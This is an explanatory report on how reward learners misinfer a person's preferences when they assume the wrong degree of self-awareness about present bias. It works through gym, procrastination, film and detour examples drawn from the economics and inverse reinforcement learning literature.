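# Reward inference errors from assuming the wrong degree of self-awareness about present bias

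## What is self-awareness about present bias, and why must a reward learner assume something about it?

Present bias is a tendency to give whatever happens now extra weight relative to everything later. A present-biased person puts off the dentist or spends money meant for savings, even though they would have advised against it a month earlier. Some people with this bias plan as though it will be gone by tomorrow, while others expect it to return and plan around it. Economists have studied this difference since the 1950s, mostly to understand saving and procrastination.

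The difference also matters when inferring preferences from behaviour. A reward learner is a system that uses a person's actions to infer their reward function, a numerical description of how much each outcome is worth to them. To do this, it needs an assumption about how people with given rewards choose. For a present-biased person, that assumption has to include how much of their own bias they foresee. If the assumption is wrong, the learner can infer preferences the person does not have.

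### Present bias and the reversal of preferences

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suppose that virtually everyone asked on February 1 would choose the seven hours. But when April 1 arrives, most people are apt to put the work off and accept the extra hour. The only difference is that April 1 is now closer, since the job and the person's information haven't changed.

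A two-parameter formula captures this. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968, and David Laibson later applied it to a single person's choices over time. In period *t* the person values a stream of rewards *u* as

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta\, u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \dots\right)$$

where costs count as negative rewards. The long-run discount factor δ is ordinary impatience, the same for every step into the future. The present bias β is a number below 1 that multiplies every later reward, however near or far, on top of that. With β = 1 the formula reduces to exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics. The worked examples below set δ to 1, as O'Donoghue and Rabin do, so that β is the only reason to treat now and later differently.

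In February both dates are in the future, so the person compares a burden of 7β with one of 8β and picks April 1 whatever β is. On April 1 the person compares 7 with 8β and delays if β is below 7/8, or 0.875. Someone with β = 0.95 is also present-biased but does the work on time, because 8 × 0.95 is 7.6, which is more than 7.

Psychologists more often use a hyperbolic curve, which gives a reward at delay *d* the weight 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* sets how steeply the weight falls. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) illustrate it with money in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which has a present value of only $55. If both sums are delayed by 30 days, the preference reverses, because $100 in 30 days has a present value of about $3.23 and $110 in 31 days about $3.44. Once the 30 days have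 passed, the person prefers the $100 again.

Like these two formulas, every way of discounting except the exponential one produces reversals for some pairs of rewards. Let *w*(*d*) be the weight on a reward at delay *d*. A person choosing between a smaller reward *x* at delay *d* and a larger reward *y* one step later prefers to wait exactly when *x*/*y* is less than *w*(*d*+1)/*w*(*d*). As time passes, *x* and *y* stay the same and *d* shrinks. If the ratio of successive weights is the same at every delay, the preference never changes. The weights are then powers of a single number, which is exponential discounting. If the ratio differs between two delays, some *x* and *y* have *x*/*y* between the two ratios, and the person will rank that pair one way at the longer delay and the other way at the shorter one. In the money example, the ratio is 1/2 for the first day and 31/32 for the step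 from day 30 to day 31, and 100/110 lies between them. In the β-δ formula with δ = 1, the ratio is β for the first step and 1 for every later one.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved the result in continuous time for a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a lifetime and keeps reconsidering the plan. The consumer confirms the original plan at every later date only if the discount falls at a constant rate. The proof requires the discount to depend on how far away a reward is from the present, not on its calendar date, and this condition will matter for reward inference. A person may give extra weight to champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday, but that weight doesn't change as the day approaches, so it causes no reversal. Likewise, someone who hates working on April 1 in particular would already choose April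 15 when asked in February.

However, preferences reverse only when the stakes are right. The same hyperbolic discounter who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow would wait the extra day for $250, whether choosing today or well in advance. Much of what present-biased people do therefore looks consistent.

### Naive, sophisticated and partially naive people

β and δ describe how a person weighs outcomes. They do not settle what the person does once a choice today depends on a choice tomorrow, because the person then has to forecast their own later behaviour. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, added a third number for that forecast. The believed future bias, written β̂, is the present bias that a person expects their future selves to have.

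A naive person is present-biased but expects not to be in the future, so β̂ = 1. A sophisticated person is present-biased and foresees it correctly, so β̂ = β. A partially naive person foresees only some of the bias, so β̂ lies between β and 1.

Strotz drew the distinction before the notation existed. He called a person who does not recognise the inconsistency a spendthrift. A person who does recognise it can bind their future self in advance, or can give up on plans they know they will break and choose the best of those they will keep. Pollak took the distinction further in a 1968 paper on consistent planning, and O'Donoghue and Rabin credit Strotz and Pollak with setting out both assumptions and developing the labels.

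An example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows how the forecast affects choices. A person can join a gym, for a reward of −1. One period later they can exercise, for a reward of −16, which brings a reward of 30 one period after that. At either decision they can instead go home, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the process. Skalse and Abate use hyperbolic discounting, but β = ½ and δ = 1 lead to the same choices and make the arithmetic easier.

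At the front desk, joining and then exercising is worth −1 + ½(−16 + 30) = 6, so the person wants to do both. On the day of the workout, exercising is worth −16 + ½ × 30 = −1, so the person goes home. Whether they join depends on whether they predict this. When deciding, they expect their later self to value exercising at −16 + 30β̂, so they expect to exercise if that number is positive.

| Person (all with β = 0.5) | β̂ | Forecast value of exercising on the day | Value of joining, at the desk | What the person does |
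|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 14, so "I will go" | 6 | Joins, then goes home |
| Partially naive | 0.6 | 2, so "I will go" | 6 | Joins, then goes home |
| Partially naive | 0.52 | −0.4, so "I won't go" | −1 | Does not join |
| Sophisticated | 0.5 | −1, so "I won't go" | −1 | Does not join |

All four people have the same rewards, the same β and the same δ. At the desk, all four would rank joining and exercising (6) first, then staying away (0), then joining and not going (−1). O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that naive and sophisticated people with the same β have identical preferences and differ only in how they expect themselves to behave. A reward learner that worked properly would therefore infer the same rewards for both, even when one buys a membership and the other walks away.

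The partially naive rows follow a two-step rule from Sarver's (2024) lecture slides, *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, for a person who must choose when to do a single task. The person first works out how a sophisticated person with bias β̂ would behave from the next period on, and expects to behave the same way. They then choose what is best today, given that forecast and their actual bias β. The person is naive if β̂ = 1 and sophisticated if β̂ = β.

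A partially naive person can behave exactly like a fully naive or a sophisticated one. In the gym example, people with β̂ below 16/30 (about 0.53) act like sophisticated people, and those above it act like fully naive people. Sarver proves that, for any fixed task of the sort he studies, there is a range of β̂ just above β in which a partially naive person behaves exactly as a sophisticated one would. The width of that range depends on the task. He also shows that, however small the gap between β̂ and β, the two people will behave very differently in some other task.

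O'Donoghue and Rabin simplify the definition of β̂ by assuming that a person is certain of it, even when it is wrong, and expects their future selves to hold the same belief. They doubt that the certainty matters much, but it is central to their analysis that people do not fully learn their true bias from experience, or at least keep underestimating it case by case. A single fixed β̂ can describe someone who has skipped the gym forty times and still expects to go tomorrow, but not someone who changes their expectations after skipping it three times.

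### Long-run reward as the yardstick

Saying that a mistake leaves someone worse off requires a standard, and a present-biased person's selves at different times disagree about which one to use. Gains and losses here are in long-run reward, which is the sum of rewards without the extra weight on the present. By that measure, joining and exercising is worth 13, staying away is worth 0, and joining without going is worth −1.

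This choice is disputable. Skalse and Abate point out that when preferences are inconsistent over time, "better" no longer has one unambiguous meaning for ways of acting, and they ask whether the "best" gym member exercises or goes home. Economists who study saving have often used a Pareto criterion, which ranks one course above another only if none of the person's selves objects. O'Donoghue and Rabin find this too strong, because a single self can block a ranking that virtually all the others support. With self-control problems, the self who has to do the unpleasant thing today nearly always objects. At the gym, the self at the desk prefers exercising to staying away by 6 and the self who collects the benefit prefers it by 30, but the self on the day objects by 1, so the Pareto criterion ranks neither option above the other. O'Donoghue and Rabin think the natural standard is what a fully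 informed person would now wish for their own future behaviour. They add that most of their welfare comparisons also hold, roughly, in Pareto terms. For example, the naive member who pays for a gym and never goes is worse off by either measure than if they had stayed away without paying.

### Inferring rewards by inverting a model of choice

Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning task of inferring a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function. To make this inference, the learner needs an observation model, which is an assumption about how a person with given rewards chooses, including how self-aware they are. Skalse and Abate call this a "behavioural model" and define it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, a rule for acting in every situation. The learner observes the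 policy, or samples of it, and works backwards through the function to infer a reward function.

Evans and colleagues do this with probabilities. Their learner considers many possible descriptions of a person. Each description combines a utility function *U* (their term for the rewards), beliefs about the world, a discount parameter *k*, a noise parameter α, and a type *Y* that specifies whether the person discounts and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated. To get a distribution over these descriptions, the learner computes how probable the observed actions would be under each one and multiplies this by the description's prior probability. The result therefore depends heavily on how the learner predicts actions from each description.

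To predict an action, the learner simulates the person's planning. The person picks action *a* in situation *s* with a probability that rises with its expected utility:

$$C(a; s, d) \propto e^{\alpha\, EU_{s,d}[a]}$$

A large α means that the person nearly always takes the better option, while α = 0 means that they choose at random. Expected utility is the discounted utility of the action itself plus that of whatever follows:

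$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

Here *d* is the delay from the present, *s′* is the next situation and *a′* is the action the person expects to take there. The two definitions depend on each other, because an action's value depends on the choice the person expects to make next, which in turn depends on the values of the actions available then.

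Self-awareness changes only the delay used in that guess. The naive planner simulates the next choice at delay *d* + 1, so *a′* comes from *C*(*s′*, *d* + 1), while the sophisticated planner simulates it at delay 0, so *a′* comes from *C*(*s′*, 0). Only the sophisticated planner predicts correctly, because the person chooses at delay 0 when they actually reach a situation. Both planners discount the consequences of the next choice in the same way, by their distance from the present.

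The gym example shows how the index works. Suppose *k* = 1, there is no noise, and the person is at the desk, where *d* = 0. The naive planner evaluates the workout decision as it looks from one step away. Exercising is then worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so the planner predicts a workout. Joining is worth −1 + 2 = 1, and the person joins. The sophisticated planner evaluates the same decision as it will look on the day. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the planner predicts going home. Joining is worth −1, and the person does not join. The equivalent step in the β-δ version is to simulate the next choice with β̂ in place of β, which can also represent partial naivety, unlike the two-valued index.

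A reward learner must specify the index, because without it the learner can't compute *a′* or make a prediction. No default is neutral. A programmer who takes standard planning code, swaps in a hyperbolic discount curve and has the simulated person pick the best plan from each new situation has built a naive observation model, perhaps without noticing. If the code instead works backwards from the last decision and lets each later self choose by its own preferences, the model is sophisticated. The learner can also infer *Y* from data, as Evans and colleagues did with short walks past a few restaurants, but it still needs a list of candidate types and a starting probability for each.

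Most work on inverse reinforcement learning doesn't need an assumption about self-awareness because it assumes exponential discounting, under which preferences never reverse and there is no reversal to anticipate. Skalse and Abate prove that naive and sophisticated planning coincide in this case, as does a third kind they call resolute. A resolute planner sticks to the preferences they had at the outset (and so joins the gym and exercises). The choice between these models matters under more realistic discounting, but Skalse and Abate leave open which of the three fits people best.

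### What happens when the assumption is wrong

A learner's observation model is misspecified when it differs from how the person chooses. A reward function rationalises some behaviour under a model if the model predicts that behaviour from it. In each case that follows, we can find out what harm misspecification does by listing all the reward functions that rationalise the observed behaviour under the assumed model and checking whether the true one is among them. If it is not, the learner will infer the wrong reward function however much data of that sort it collects. If it is, the learner may still infer another reward function in the set, but the assumption has not forced the error.

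In the April work example, let *c*₁ be the cost of working on April 1 and *c*₂ the cost of working on April 15, with true values of 7 and 8, and let the true β be 0.8. On April 1 the person compares 7 with 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 and delays. Under a model with the right β, the delay is consistent with any costs where *c*₁ is greater than 0.8*c*₂, including the true ones. Under a model with no present bias, *c*₁ must be greater than *c*₂, so the learner will wrongly infer that eight hours of work on April 15 bother this person less than seven hours on April 1.

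β̂ appears nowhere in these inequalities. A single choice between two fixed dates involves no forecast of one's own later choices, so naive and sophisticated people act alike, as O'Donoghue and Rabin note of one-shot choices generally. Errors about self-awareness need at least two linked decisions, as at the gym.

Now suppose that the learner without present bias also saw the February choice. February requires *c*₁ to be less than *c*₂ and April requires the opposite, so no fixed pair of costs rationalises both. Something else in the learner's picture of the person has to absorb the misfit, and the same options are open to a learner that is wrong about self-awareness:

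- It can change the reward, for instance by trusting the April choice over the February one and settling on *c*₁ greater than *c*₂.
- It can invent a reward term, such as a pleasure in putting things off, which the person does not feel.
- It can get β wrong. This is closed to a learner that has fixed β at 1, but one that fixes β̂ and leaves β free can adjust β until the behaviour fits.
- It can add noise, lowering α and treating one of the two choices as a slip.
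- It can posit a false belief, for example that by April 1 the person thought the later job had shrunk to six hours.
- It can suppose that the person's preferences changed between February and April, and fit a separate reward function to each.

Which of these the learner picks depends on what its designers allowed and on the starting probabilities. Evans and colleagues' learner can vary utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise, but it holds the utility function fixed over time, so it cannot infer that preferences changed. If it also had the wrong type *Y* built in, it would have to adjust the other four to fit the person's behavior.

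Extra noise is less harmful than a changed or invented reward, because it mostly discards information and leaves the learner unsure, while a changed or invented reward can leave it confident and wrong. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a person who gets fat from eating potato chips, either because of a self-control problem or because the pleasure outweighs the cost to them. Both explanations fit what the person eats, but only the first implies that they eat too many chips.

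Predicting a person's behavior accurately does not ensure that a learner has inferred their values correctly. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A learner that infers that this person simply likes cigarettes may predict tomorrow's smoking very well but still be wrong about what the person values.

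## What does a learner conclude when it takes a naive person for a sophisticated one?

Unless something surprises them, sophisticated people get the outcome they expected when they took the first step. A learner that assumes sophistication therefore treats a person's later actions as ones the person foresaw. When someone buys something or puts something off, the learner infers which rewards would justify that choice to somebody who knew what they would do next.

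A naive person acts on a false forecast of their own later behavior. A learner that takes them for sophisticated puts the actual outcome into the inequality where the forecast belongs, so it infers rewards that would justify the choice if the person had foreseen that outcome.

The examples below of the gym, the films and the unfinished projects come from published work, but the inferences from them are new to this report. O'Donoghue and Rabin were not writing about reward learning, and Skalse and Abate leave the case of a learner with the wrong discount function to future work.

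### Buying a membership and going home

A naive person with hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + *t*) joins a gym and then goes home without exercising. The true rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit.

Suppose the learner knows the weights and has to infer the rewards *j* for joining, *e* for exercising and *b* for the benefit, with going home fixed at 0. It has two observations:

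- The person went home on the day, so *e* + *b*/2 is below 0. This is correct, since the true value is −1.
- The person joined. A sophisticated person would have known that they were going to go home, so joining would have brought them *j* and nothing else. They would have joined only if *j* was at least 0.

The true *j* is −1, so the learner can't infer it. Changing *e* or *b* doesn't help, because a person who foresees going home expects to receive neither. Changing the discount rate doesn't help either, because the fee is due immediately. The learner has to conclude that this person likes buying gym memberships, or at least doesn't mind paying for them. A naive model would instead require *j* + *e*/2 + *b*/3 to be at least 0, and with the true rewards it is 1.

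A learner that knows the fee has negative reward can assign the positive reward to a different step. If *j* stays at −1, then going home as a member has to be worth at least 2, since it comes one step later and counts half. Perhaps the person enjoys walking out with the card in their pocket. Behaviour can't determine which explanation is right. Skalse and Abate prove that even complete knowledge of a noisy sophisticated person's choices determines only how the options compare at each decision, and many different ways of assigning reward along the way give the same comparisons.

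The error also occurs with the noisy versions of both kinds of planning, which Skalse and Abate also define. With a noise parameter α of 1, the naive person joins on about 73% of visits to the desk and, once a member, exercises about 27% of the time. A learner that assumes noisy sophistication can match both percentages exactly by inferring that exercising is worth −1 on the day, which is right, and that joining is worth +1, which is off by 2. If the learner doesn't know α, it can't determine the size of *j*, but it still infers that *j* is positive because the person joins more often than not.

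### Reading a broken plan as a change of heart

If the designers let the reward function change over time, the learner can reach a more believable explanation. Suppose the fee stays at −1 and the workout at −16, but *b* can differ between the two days. A sophisticated person pays the fee only if they expect to exercise, and they will exercise only if −16 + *b*/2 is positive. The learner therefore infers that *b* was above 32 when the person joined and below 32 on the later day, when they went home. It concludes that the person lost interest in being fit after joining, although *b* was actually 30 on both days.

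On this reading, the person also failed to foresee the change in their tastes, or they would not have spent the money. The learner therefore assumes, oddly, that people can mispredict their own tastes but not their own present bias.

Loss of interest and naive present bias predict different behavior. Someone who has lost interest in fitness should not join again, whereas a naive person joins again at the next opportunity because exercise still looks worthwhile from a distance. To explain this as a change in interest, the learner has to assume that the wish for fitness returns before every sign-up and fades before every workout. It can do so because a reward function that is free to change at every step fits any sequence of choices, which means the person's behavior can never reveal the learner's mistake.

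Asking the person may not help much. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) models someone who stubbornly underestimates an undesirable motive and attributes the resulting behaviour to other considerations. The paper applies this model to partially naive present bias. Such a gym member might well say that they had been busy, or that fitness had stopped mattering to them, and a learner that already believed their preferences had changed would take the answer as confirmation.

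### Thirty days of waiting

At the gym the learner invents a liking. When a naive person keeps putting off a chore, it makes a cost disappear.

Suppose a job takes effort worth 10. A person can do it from day 0 and must do it by day 30. Each day of delay adds 1 to a fee that they pay later. Their β is 0.9. Doing the job today means 10 in effort now, while doing it tomorrow means 10 in effort and 1 in fees, which they discount to 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. A naive person expects to do it tomorrow, so they wait. The next day they face the same comparison, since they owe the earlier fees either way. They keep waiting until day 30 and pay 30 in fees.

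A sophisticated person with the same rewards does the job on day 0. They prefer waiting to acting now only if the fees that build up before the job gets done are below 10/0.9 − 10, or about 1.11. The fees are 1 for a one-day delay and 2 for a two-day delay, so the longest delay they prefer to acting at once is one day. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, call this the maximum tolerable delay. On day 29 the person would wait, since that delays the job by only one day. On day 28 they know this, so they would do the job rather than delay it by two days. On day 27 they would wait for day 28. The same reasoning applies to earlier days, so they would do the job on any even-numbered day if it were still undone, including day 0.

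A learner sees the naive person wait for thirty days. It knows that the effort is 10 and β is 0.9, assumes the person is sophisticated, and has to infer the daily cost of delay. A sophisticated person would have known on day 0 that the job wouldn't get done until day 30, and must have found that acceptable. The learner therefore concludes that the thirty days of delay cost the person less than 1.11 in total, or less than 0.037 a day, when they actually cost 30.

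The error grows as the learner watches for longer. After seeing the person wait *k* days, the learner must infer a daily cost below 1.11/*k*. Two days rule out the true value of 1, and ten days lower the limit to 0.11.

The cost of delay is only one of the numbers that the learner could bend. If it already knows that cost, the same thirty waits force an error elsewhere:

| What the learner has to infer, with the rest known | True value | What sophistication requires |
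|---|---|---|
| Cost of each day's delay | 1 | Below 0.037 |
| Effort of the job | 10 | Above 270 |
| Present bias β | 0.9 | Below 0.25 |

If the learner estimates β, it gets the rewards right but infers that a mildly biased person cares less than a quarter as much about tomorrow as about today. If it estimates effort instead, it infers that the person finds an ordinary chore almost unbearable. Under a naive model with the correct β and effort, thirty waits are consistent with any daily cost below 1.11, a range that includes the true value but doesn't identify it.

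In their 1999 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin trace the difference to how many decisions the delay involves. A sophisticated person who puts off an unpleasant task decides once, knowing how long the delay will be. A naive person decides again every day, each time expecting to delay by only one day, so even a β as close to 1 as 0.9 can lead to a 30-day delay. The learner mistakes these thirty decisions to wait one more day for a single decision to wait thirty days.

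This can also happen with a partly naive person. Anyone with β̂ above 10/11 (about 0.91) expects to do the job tomorrow and so waits all month. A person with β̂ = 0.92 waits even though they foresee four fifths of their own bias.

### The report and the films

In the chore example the learner gets the size of a cost wrong. When the costs differ from week to week, it can also get the person's ranking of them wrong, as another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples shows. Someone who goes to the cinema every Saturday has to write a report on one of the next four, and will miss that week's film. The films are a mediocre one worth 3, a good one worth 5, a great one worth 8 and a Johnny Depp film worth 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever they write it. With β = 1/2, the choices go like this:

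| Saturday | Film missed | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 against ½ × 5 = 2.5, so waits | 3 against ½ × 5 = 2.5, so waits |
| 2 | 5 | 5 against ½ × 8 = 4, so waits | 5 against ½ × 13 = 6.5, so writes the report |
| 3 | 8 | 8 against ½ × 13 = 6.5, so waits | Would wait, for the same reason |
| 4 | 13 | Has to write the report | Has already written it |

A person without present bias would write the report on the first Saturday. The naive person always expects to write it the following week, and ends up missing the Johnny Depp film, which they most wanted to see. The sophisticated person writes it on the second Saturday, because they know they would put it off again on the third and then miss that film. On the first Saturday they already know they will write it on the second, so they are willing to wait a week.

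Suppose the learner sees the report done in week 4. It is given β and the values of the first three films, and has to infer the value *x* of the last. If the person is sophisticated, they knew from the start that they would miss the last film. Waiting on the third Saturday then requires 8 to be more than *x*/2, so *x* is below 16. Waiting on the second requires 5 to be more than *x*/2, so *x* is below 10. Waiting on the first requires 3 to be more than *x*/2, so *x* is below 6.

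The learner concludes that the Johnny Depp film is worth less than 6 to this person, when its true value is 13. It therefore ranks the film below the great one, which is worth 8, and gets the person's favourite wrong. Under a naive model, the comparison from the third Saturday is enough, and the Depp film could be worth anything below 16.

If the learner knows that *x* is 13 but not the values of the earlier films, it must conclude that the mediocre and good films are each worth more than 6.5, which makes the person's tastes look much flatter than they are. If it knows all four values but not β, it concludes that β is below 3/13 (about 0.23).

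The learner can also infer a reward with the wrong sign. O'Donoghue and Rabin give a three-period example in which a person has to do something exactly once. Acting in the first period has no cost and brings a later reward of 1. Acting in the second has a cost of 5 and brings a later reward of 8, and acting in the third has a cost of 1 and brings no reward. A naive person with β = 1/2 skips the first period because acting then is worth 0.5, while they expect waiting to be worth ½ × (8 − 5) = 1.5. In the second period, acting is worth 4 − 5 = −1 and waiting is worth −0.5, so they wait again. They end up acting in the third period, at a cost of 1 and with no reward, although they could have had a reward of 1 at no cost by acting in the first.

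A learner that assumes sophistication concludes that the person foresaw all of this. It infers that in the first period they preferred the final outcome, worth −0.5 viewed from that period, to half of whatever the free reward was worth to them. The learner therefore concludes that the free reward was worth less than −1 to them, when in fact they would have liked it.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that in tasks like these, where the costs come first, naive people sometimes end up with an outcome that is worse from every point of view than another they could have had, but sophisticated people never do. A learner that assumes sophistication rules out such outcomes before it gets any data, so it cannot recognize the blunder as a mistake. It has to interpret each such outcome as something that at least one of the person's selves wanted.

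### Projects started and never finished

In *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, O'Donoghue and Rabin study two-stage projects in which each stage has a cost and the benefits begin only after the second. They prove that a sophisticated person, like someone with no present bias, either finishes such a project or never starts it. The proof for sophisticated people assumes that they expect to do the second stage either right after the first or never. A naive person may start the project intending to finish, then put off the second stage forever, as in the gym membership example.

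Suppose someone with β = 0.9 wants to build a garden shed. The first stage costs 4 and the second costs 10. The finished shed is worth 1 a day, and 200 days of use remain when the person could first do the second stage. They do the first stage at once, because waiting a day would save them only 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and lose them 0.9 in use. But putting off the second stage for a day saves 0.1 × 10 = 1 and loses the same 0.9. So they put it off, and do so again the next day, as they would with the thirty-day chore if it had no deadline.

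A learner that assumes sophistication makes two errors here. It infers that the person knew they would never finish, so laying the foundations must have been worth doing for its own sake. It therefore estimates the cost of that stage at zero or less, when the true cost is 4. It also infers that the person didn't think the shed was worth 10 more units of effort. Since the person weighs the shed's benefits at 0.9, the learner concludes that those benefits total less than 10/0.9, or about 11.1, when they actually total 200.

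At the gym, the learner made only the first of these errors. It was right that exercising wasn't worth it to the person on the day. On any of roughly the first 180 days, the builder would much rather finish the shed that day than never finish it, and puts it off only because finishing the next day looks slightly better. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish these two reasons for not acting and use the word "procrastination" only for the builder's.

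If the expensive stage comes first instead, the same naive person never starts. The learner then has no reason to infer a liking for foundations, but it still badly underrates the shed. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a sophisticated person passes up a project only if its costs exceed β times its benefits. With costs of 14 and β = 0.9, the learner would infer that the shed is worth at most about 16.

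They also prove that, however much effort a first stage takes, there is some combination of second-stage effort and benefit for which a naive or partially naive person completes the first stage and never the second. The liking that the learner has to invent must be large enough to cancel all the effort spent on the first stage.

Such projects may not be rare, since O'Donoghue and Rabin find that naive people tend to choose badly when they can decide how to divide up the work. In one example, a project takes twelve hours, with at most eight on any one day. The preference for immediate relief that causes procrastination also favours doing four hours today and leaving eight for tomorrow, and the person is most likely to put off an eight-hour day.

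### Would a learner put it down to noise?

Most reward learners allow for some error in people's choices, so one could object that a sensible learner would treat an unused membership as a slip. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) write that people are usually assumed to be noisily optimal, but that real people often have systematic biases instead.

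The objection is fair for a single purchase. With α = 1, a noisy sophisticated person with the true rewards would still join the gym on about 27% of visits, so one unused membership is weak evidence of what they like.

The sophisticated model can't plausibly explain thirty days of putting off the chore, even if the learner knows the true costs and the true β and can choose any noise level. At α = 0, the person tosses a coin each day, and the probability of waiting thirty days in a row is about one in a billion. Less noise doesn't raise that probability. A sophisticated person has reason to wait today only if they are very likely to do the chore tomorrow, so waiting can't be the likely choice on two consecutive days. At every noise level, the chance of waiting on both days is at most a quarter, the same as with coin tosses.

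If the learner instead sets the cost of delay to zero, waiting beats working by 1 every day (9 against 10). With α = 5, the probability of thirty waits is then about 82%. The learner would need to start out almost 900 million times more confident in a delay cost of 1 than in a cost of zero to favor noise as the explanation. Noise fits poorly because random errors would sometimes make this person do the job early, and they never do.

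*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, describes a simulation that suggests the same conclusion, though it involves a different wrong assumption. A simulated person has about ten days to do a task and puts it off until the last chance. Working lowers utility by 1, and each day of waiting takes 0.1 off the eventual reward. One learner assumes the person chooses noisily and has no present bias, while the other also allows for naive hyperbolic discounting. Neither considers sophisticated planning, so the simulation tests how well noise can account for procrastination in general, not the effect of a mistake about self-awareness.

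With two days left, the learner that allows only for noise infers with near certainty that the person doesn't care enough about the task to do it, and gives last-minute work a probability of 0.005. The other learner gives it about 0.2. When the person then does the work, the first learner infers that the reward far outweighs the effort of working and that the person's choices are extremely noisy. The second learner also raises its estimate of the reward but hardly changes its estimate of the noise.

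So the learner did eventually attribute the misfit to noise, but only after the person had done something that a low reward couldn't explain. Until then, it accounted for the misfit by inferring the wrong reward. In the thirty-day chore, the person never does anything that a low reward can't explain, because they have no choice on the last day.

A learner could also let the costs themselves vary from day to day, which is more realistic than adding noise to the choice. A sophisticated person might then reasonably buy a membership and not use it. Suppose that exercising costs only 10 on some days, and that the person would go on those days. When they are at the desk deciding whether to join, such a workout is worth −10/2 + 30/3 = 5, so paying 1 makes sense if at least one day in five is easy. The learner could then attribute an unused membership to bad luck. But if one day in five is easy,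 twenty unused memberships in a row would have a probability of about 1%, and by then the learner would again conclude that the person likes paying fees.

For the timing of a single task, though, varying costs can hide the error completely. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study a person whose net benefit from doing a task is drawn afresh each period from the same distribution. Suppose the chance of finishing, for someone who hasn't yet finished, never falls as the deadline approaches. Then, whatever β and δ one assumes, some distribution of benefits explains the record if the person is sophisticated, and some distribution explains it if they are fully naive. Weeks of waiting followed by a rush at the deadline fit this pattern. A learner with the wrong assumption would fit such a record perfectly, without unusual noise, and would have no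 sign that the benefits it had inferred were wrong.

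## What does a learner conclude when it takes a sophisticated person for a naive one?

A learner that assumes a person is naive treats each action as the first step of the plan that looks best to the person at that moment.

Sophisticated people often pass over their favourite plan because they know they would abandon it. They may take a longer route, turn something down or act early instead. A naive person, who expects to follow through, would have no reason to take these precautions, so a learner that assumes naivety has to attribute them to the person's tastes.

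As before, most of the examples are published ones and the inferences from them are derived here.

### The long way to the café

In an example from Evans and colleagues, a doughnut shop stands on the shortest route to a vegetarian café. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by that route but ends up eating doughnuts. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

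Suppose β is 1/2, the doughnut is worth 6, the café is worth 10 and the extra walking on the detour is worth −2. In front of the shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, one step later, is worth 5, so Beth would eat the doughnut. When she chooses her route, all of these rewards are in the future, so β shrinks them equally. She compares 10 − 2 = 8 for the detour with 6 for the direct route, and takes the detour.

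A naive person would expect to walk past the shop, so they would compare 8 with 10 and take the direct route. No values for the café, the doughnut or β would change that choice, since the direct route leads to the same café without the extra walk. A learner that assumes naivety therefore has to add something to the reward function. It can wrongly infer either that Beth enjoys the longer walk enough to offset its penalty of 2, or that passing the shop lowers her reward by at least 2.

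The invented aversion to the shop is the more misleading of the two, since Beth avoids the shop because she likes doughnuts. If a doughnut were worth less than 5 to her, she would walk straight past. More data can also push the learner towards this error. When the shop is closed, Beth takes the direct route, which someone who loved the longer walk would not do, so the learner concludes that she dislikes being near an open doughnut shop.

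Under the correct model, the detour implies that the café is worth more than 8, or the detour would not be worth the trouble, and less than 12, or Beth could resist the doughnut. Evans and colleagues' learner, which considers both kinds of planner, finds a similar balance between how much Beth likes the café and how steeply she discounts. A learner that assumes naivety and infers an aversion loses the upper limit, so it cannot rule out that the café is worth 100.

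If the learner can also vary Beth's beliefs, it can make another error. In a second version of the walk, a noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it, so Evans and colleagues' learner assigns some probability to her having wanted noodles. If the learner ruled out sophistication, that explanation would become more probable, and the learner could infer that Beth likes noodles and falsely believed the shop was open.

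People seem to be better at this. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to judge explanations of the two walks. For Beth's route, they gave the highest ratings to explanations that she was avoiding temptation, and lower ratings to the explanation that she liked long walks.

In a similar example from Shah and colleagues, the sophisticated planner avoids a small, tempting reward by taking a longer and more dangerous path. A learner that assumes the planner is naive could conclude that the planner doesn't mind danger.

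Noise can explain a single detour, but not the same detour every day. With α = 1, a noisy naive person with Beth's rewards takes the detour about 27% of the time, so the chance of them taking it ten days in a row is about two in a million.

### Never joining the gym

The sophisticated person doesn't join the gym, although a naive person with the same rewards would. A learner that knows the fee and the effort but assumes the person is naive therefore infers that the fitness benefit, *b*, is too small to justify joining. With weights of 1/(1 + *t*), it concludes that −1 − 16/2 + *b*/3 ≤ 0, so *b* is at most 27, when it is actually 30.

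The error is larger with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. The learner then infers a benefit of at most 18, which would make the long-run reward from joining and exercising at most 1, when it is actually 13.

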